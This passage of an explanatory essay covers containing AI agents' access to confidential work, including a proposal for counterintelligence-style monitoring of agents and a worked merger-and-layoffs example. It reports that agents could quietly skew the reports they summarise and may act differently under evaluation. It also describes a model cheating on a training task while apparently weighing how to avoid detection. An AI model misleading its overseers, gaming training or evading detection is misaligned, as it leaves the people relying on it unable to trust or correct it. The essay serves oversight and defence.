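When a matter closes, its owner should remove both people and agents from the folder, the channel and any recurring invitation. The owner should also cancel the agents' scheduled jobs and deal with what they saved, including transcripts. *AI Meeting Assistants* (Thomas and Pregasen, 2026) points out that meeting assistants can build searchable archives of old conversations. A transcript left in the archive could turn up in another agent's search years later.

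Removing outdated access has the best support of these practices. According to DWW's *An Otter Disaster*, the outdated invitation was one of two security gaps behind the Ontario breach. Lingering access also helped Ernest Oldham and some of the saboteurs whom Keeney and colleagues studied.

### Graves's counterintelligence officer

Someone still has to read the record. Melissa Graves, who chairs intelligence and security studies at the American military college The Citadel, proposes a job for that person in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026). She wants spy agencies to apply counterintelligence, the work of detecting and countering enemy spies, to their own AI agents.

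Graves starts from remarks that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, made in April 2026. Ellis expected the agency to build AI co-workers into its analysis software within a couple of years to help draft key judgements. An agent in that position selects, ranks and summarises reports before an analyst sees them, so it could mislead the agency without leaking anything. Graves compares it to Kim Philby, who led British intelligence's anti-Soviet counterintelligence section while spying for the Soviet Union. Philby stole secrets, but his post also allowed him to influence how British and American officials saw the Soviets.

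Graves doesn't count every fault as a counterintelligence problem. A wrong answer is a matter of accuracy, and a break-in is a matter of cyber security. Her concern is with systems that have trusted access, some freedom to decide and influence over what the organisation believes, while their workings remain hard to inspect. For these she proposes:

- **An officer inside the agency.** The officer would have a security clearance, a counterintelligence background and enough technical knowledge to follow a model audit. Each day the officer would review which agents touched which data and which reports they helped to shape. The officer would also check whether agents behaved differently when the stakes were high, and whether their answers matched what inspection tools suggested was happening inside the model. Graves expects most oddities to have innocent explanations.
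- **Repeated vetting.** Agencies recheck cleared staff because people and threats change. They would likewise recheck a model when its training changed, when its developer found new failures, or when it got different work.
- **A damage assessment.** If an agent proved unreliable, the agency would trace what its reports had said, which decisions had relied on them and which judgements to reopen. The supplier can patch a model, but it can't recall an intelligence estimate.

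The inspection tools she has in mind include one from Anthropic that translates a model's internal activity into rough text. In one case she describes, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while the tool's output suggested it was considering how to avoid detection. An officer who read only the model's answers might have missed this sign.

An ordinary company could adopt much of this without the spy vocabulary. If it discovered that an agent had misread supplier contracts for six months, it would need a list of the summaries the agent wrote and the purchases that followed from them. Few companies keep such a list. A log of what the agent read would supply only part of it, so the company would also have to record where the agent's work went.

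### Objections to borrowing from spycatchers

Graves acknowledges that models don't betray anyone for money or ideology. She also points out that people can pause, copy and test a model but not a human officer, and she takes this as a reason to inspect models more closely.

Vetting a model is less informative than vetting a person, however, because the risk depends so much on what each agent can access. The same model might run a calendar in one department and read the payroll in another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and that controls designed for people don't always work on agents. They also want AI security to remain part of ordinary cyber security rather than become a separate discipline. Graves thinks existing checks leave out whether an agent still deserves its access. A company could satisfy both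 Graves and the agencies by having its existing security team ask her questions.

The reviewer creates a risk too. Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence while he was spying. Someone who can see what every agent opened could learn a lot from the file names alone, so the reviewer should see codes instead of names until a problem justifies looking further. Somebody else should check the reviewer's searches.

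Reviewing the logs also takes time. Suppose a company has 400 agents that each open 150 items a day. The day's log would have 60,000 entries, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 167 hours to read it. If software flagged only the items outside an agent's approved list, and those were one in a thousand, the reviewer would have 60 to examine. At five minutes each, that would take five hours. The saving depends on accurate lists, which other people have to maintain.

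It makes more sense to ask employees for a decision when an agent joins a sensitive channel than each time it opens a file. Asking them to approve everything risks what NIST calls "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" without thinking to keep their work moving. The AEPD also warns against "security theatre", meaning measures that an organisation keeps adding without evidence that they serve a purpose.

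### A merger and 300 layoffs

Suppose Priya's company plans to merge with a Portuguese rival and cut 300 jobs. Eight employees, including Priya, and four outside advisers work on the plan in a shared folder, a chat channel and a weekly video meeting. Every employee has an AI assistant that can open whatever its user can.

By default, the folder sits inside a finance drive that 25 other employees can open, and four IT staff can open every folder. Three company-wide agents, for search, HR questions and chat, also have access. The company's note-taker and two brought by the advisers attend the meetings. The advisers' assistants read their mail, and their law firm uses an agent to review contracts.

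Under the new practices, the company gives the folder its own access list and keeps the plan out of email. It sets up one agent for the merger documents and another for the layoffs, with separate memories. The host admits the company's note-taker to merger meetings but not to layoff meetings. The law firm's agent may read only the contracts, and the advisers agree to keep their other agents away from the plan.

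| Agents able to read some or all of the plan | Ordinary defaults | New practices |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants of the eight employees on the project | 8 | 0 |
| Assistants of 25 other finance staff | 25 | 0 |
| Assistants of four IT staff | 4 | 0 |
| Company-wide search, HR and chat agents | 3 | 0 |
| Company's note-taker | 1 | 1 |
| Advisers' note-takers | 2 | 0 |
| Advisers' assistants | 4 | 0 |
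| Law firm's contract agent | 1 | 1 |
| New merger and layoffs agents | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **48** | **4** |

Only the layoffs agent can now read the names of the people who will lose their jobs. The merger agent reads both secret files and outside documents, so under the Rule of 2 a person has to approve anything it sends.

Shutting the finance and IT staff out of the folder removes 29 agents. The company could have done that to protect the plan from curious colleagues, without considering AI. Decisions about the agents themselves remove another 17 and add two.

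The low total is fragile. If somebody emails a draft to all twelve people on the project, their assistants can read it and the total rises to 16. The company also has no way to check what the advisers' software does. And the table leaves out agents that might work out the plan from travel bookings or translation requests without opening the folder.

The project slows down. Priya's usual assistant can't prepare her for the weekly meeting, and somebody has to take the minutes on layoffs by hand. A new adviser may lose a day waiting for access. Nobody can ask a single agent whether the savings from the layoffs justify the price of the merger, so someone on both lists has to get the total savings, without the names, from the layoffs agent and give it to the merger agent.

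The restrictions can also hurt people outside the project. The company's recruitment software has no access to the layoff plans, so it may keep offering jobs in a department that is about to close, and someone could leave a secure post to accept one. To prevent that, a person on the list has to stop the hiring without explaining why, and staff may guess from the sudden freeze that layoffs are coming.
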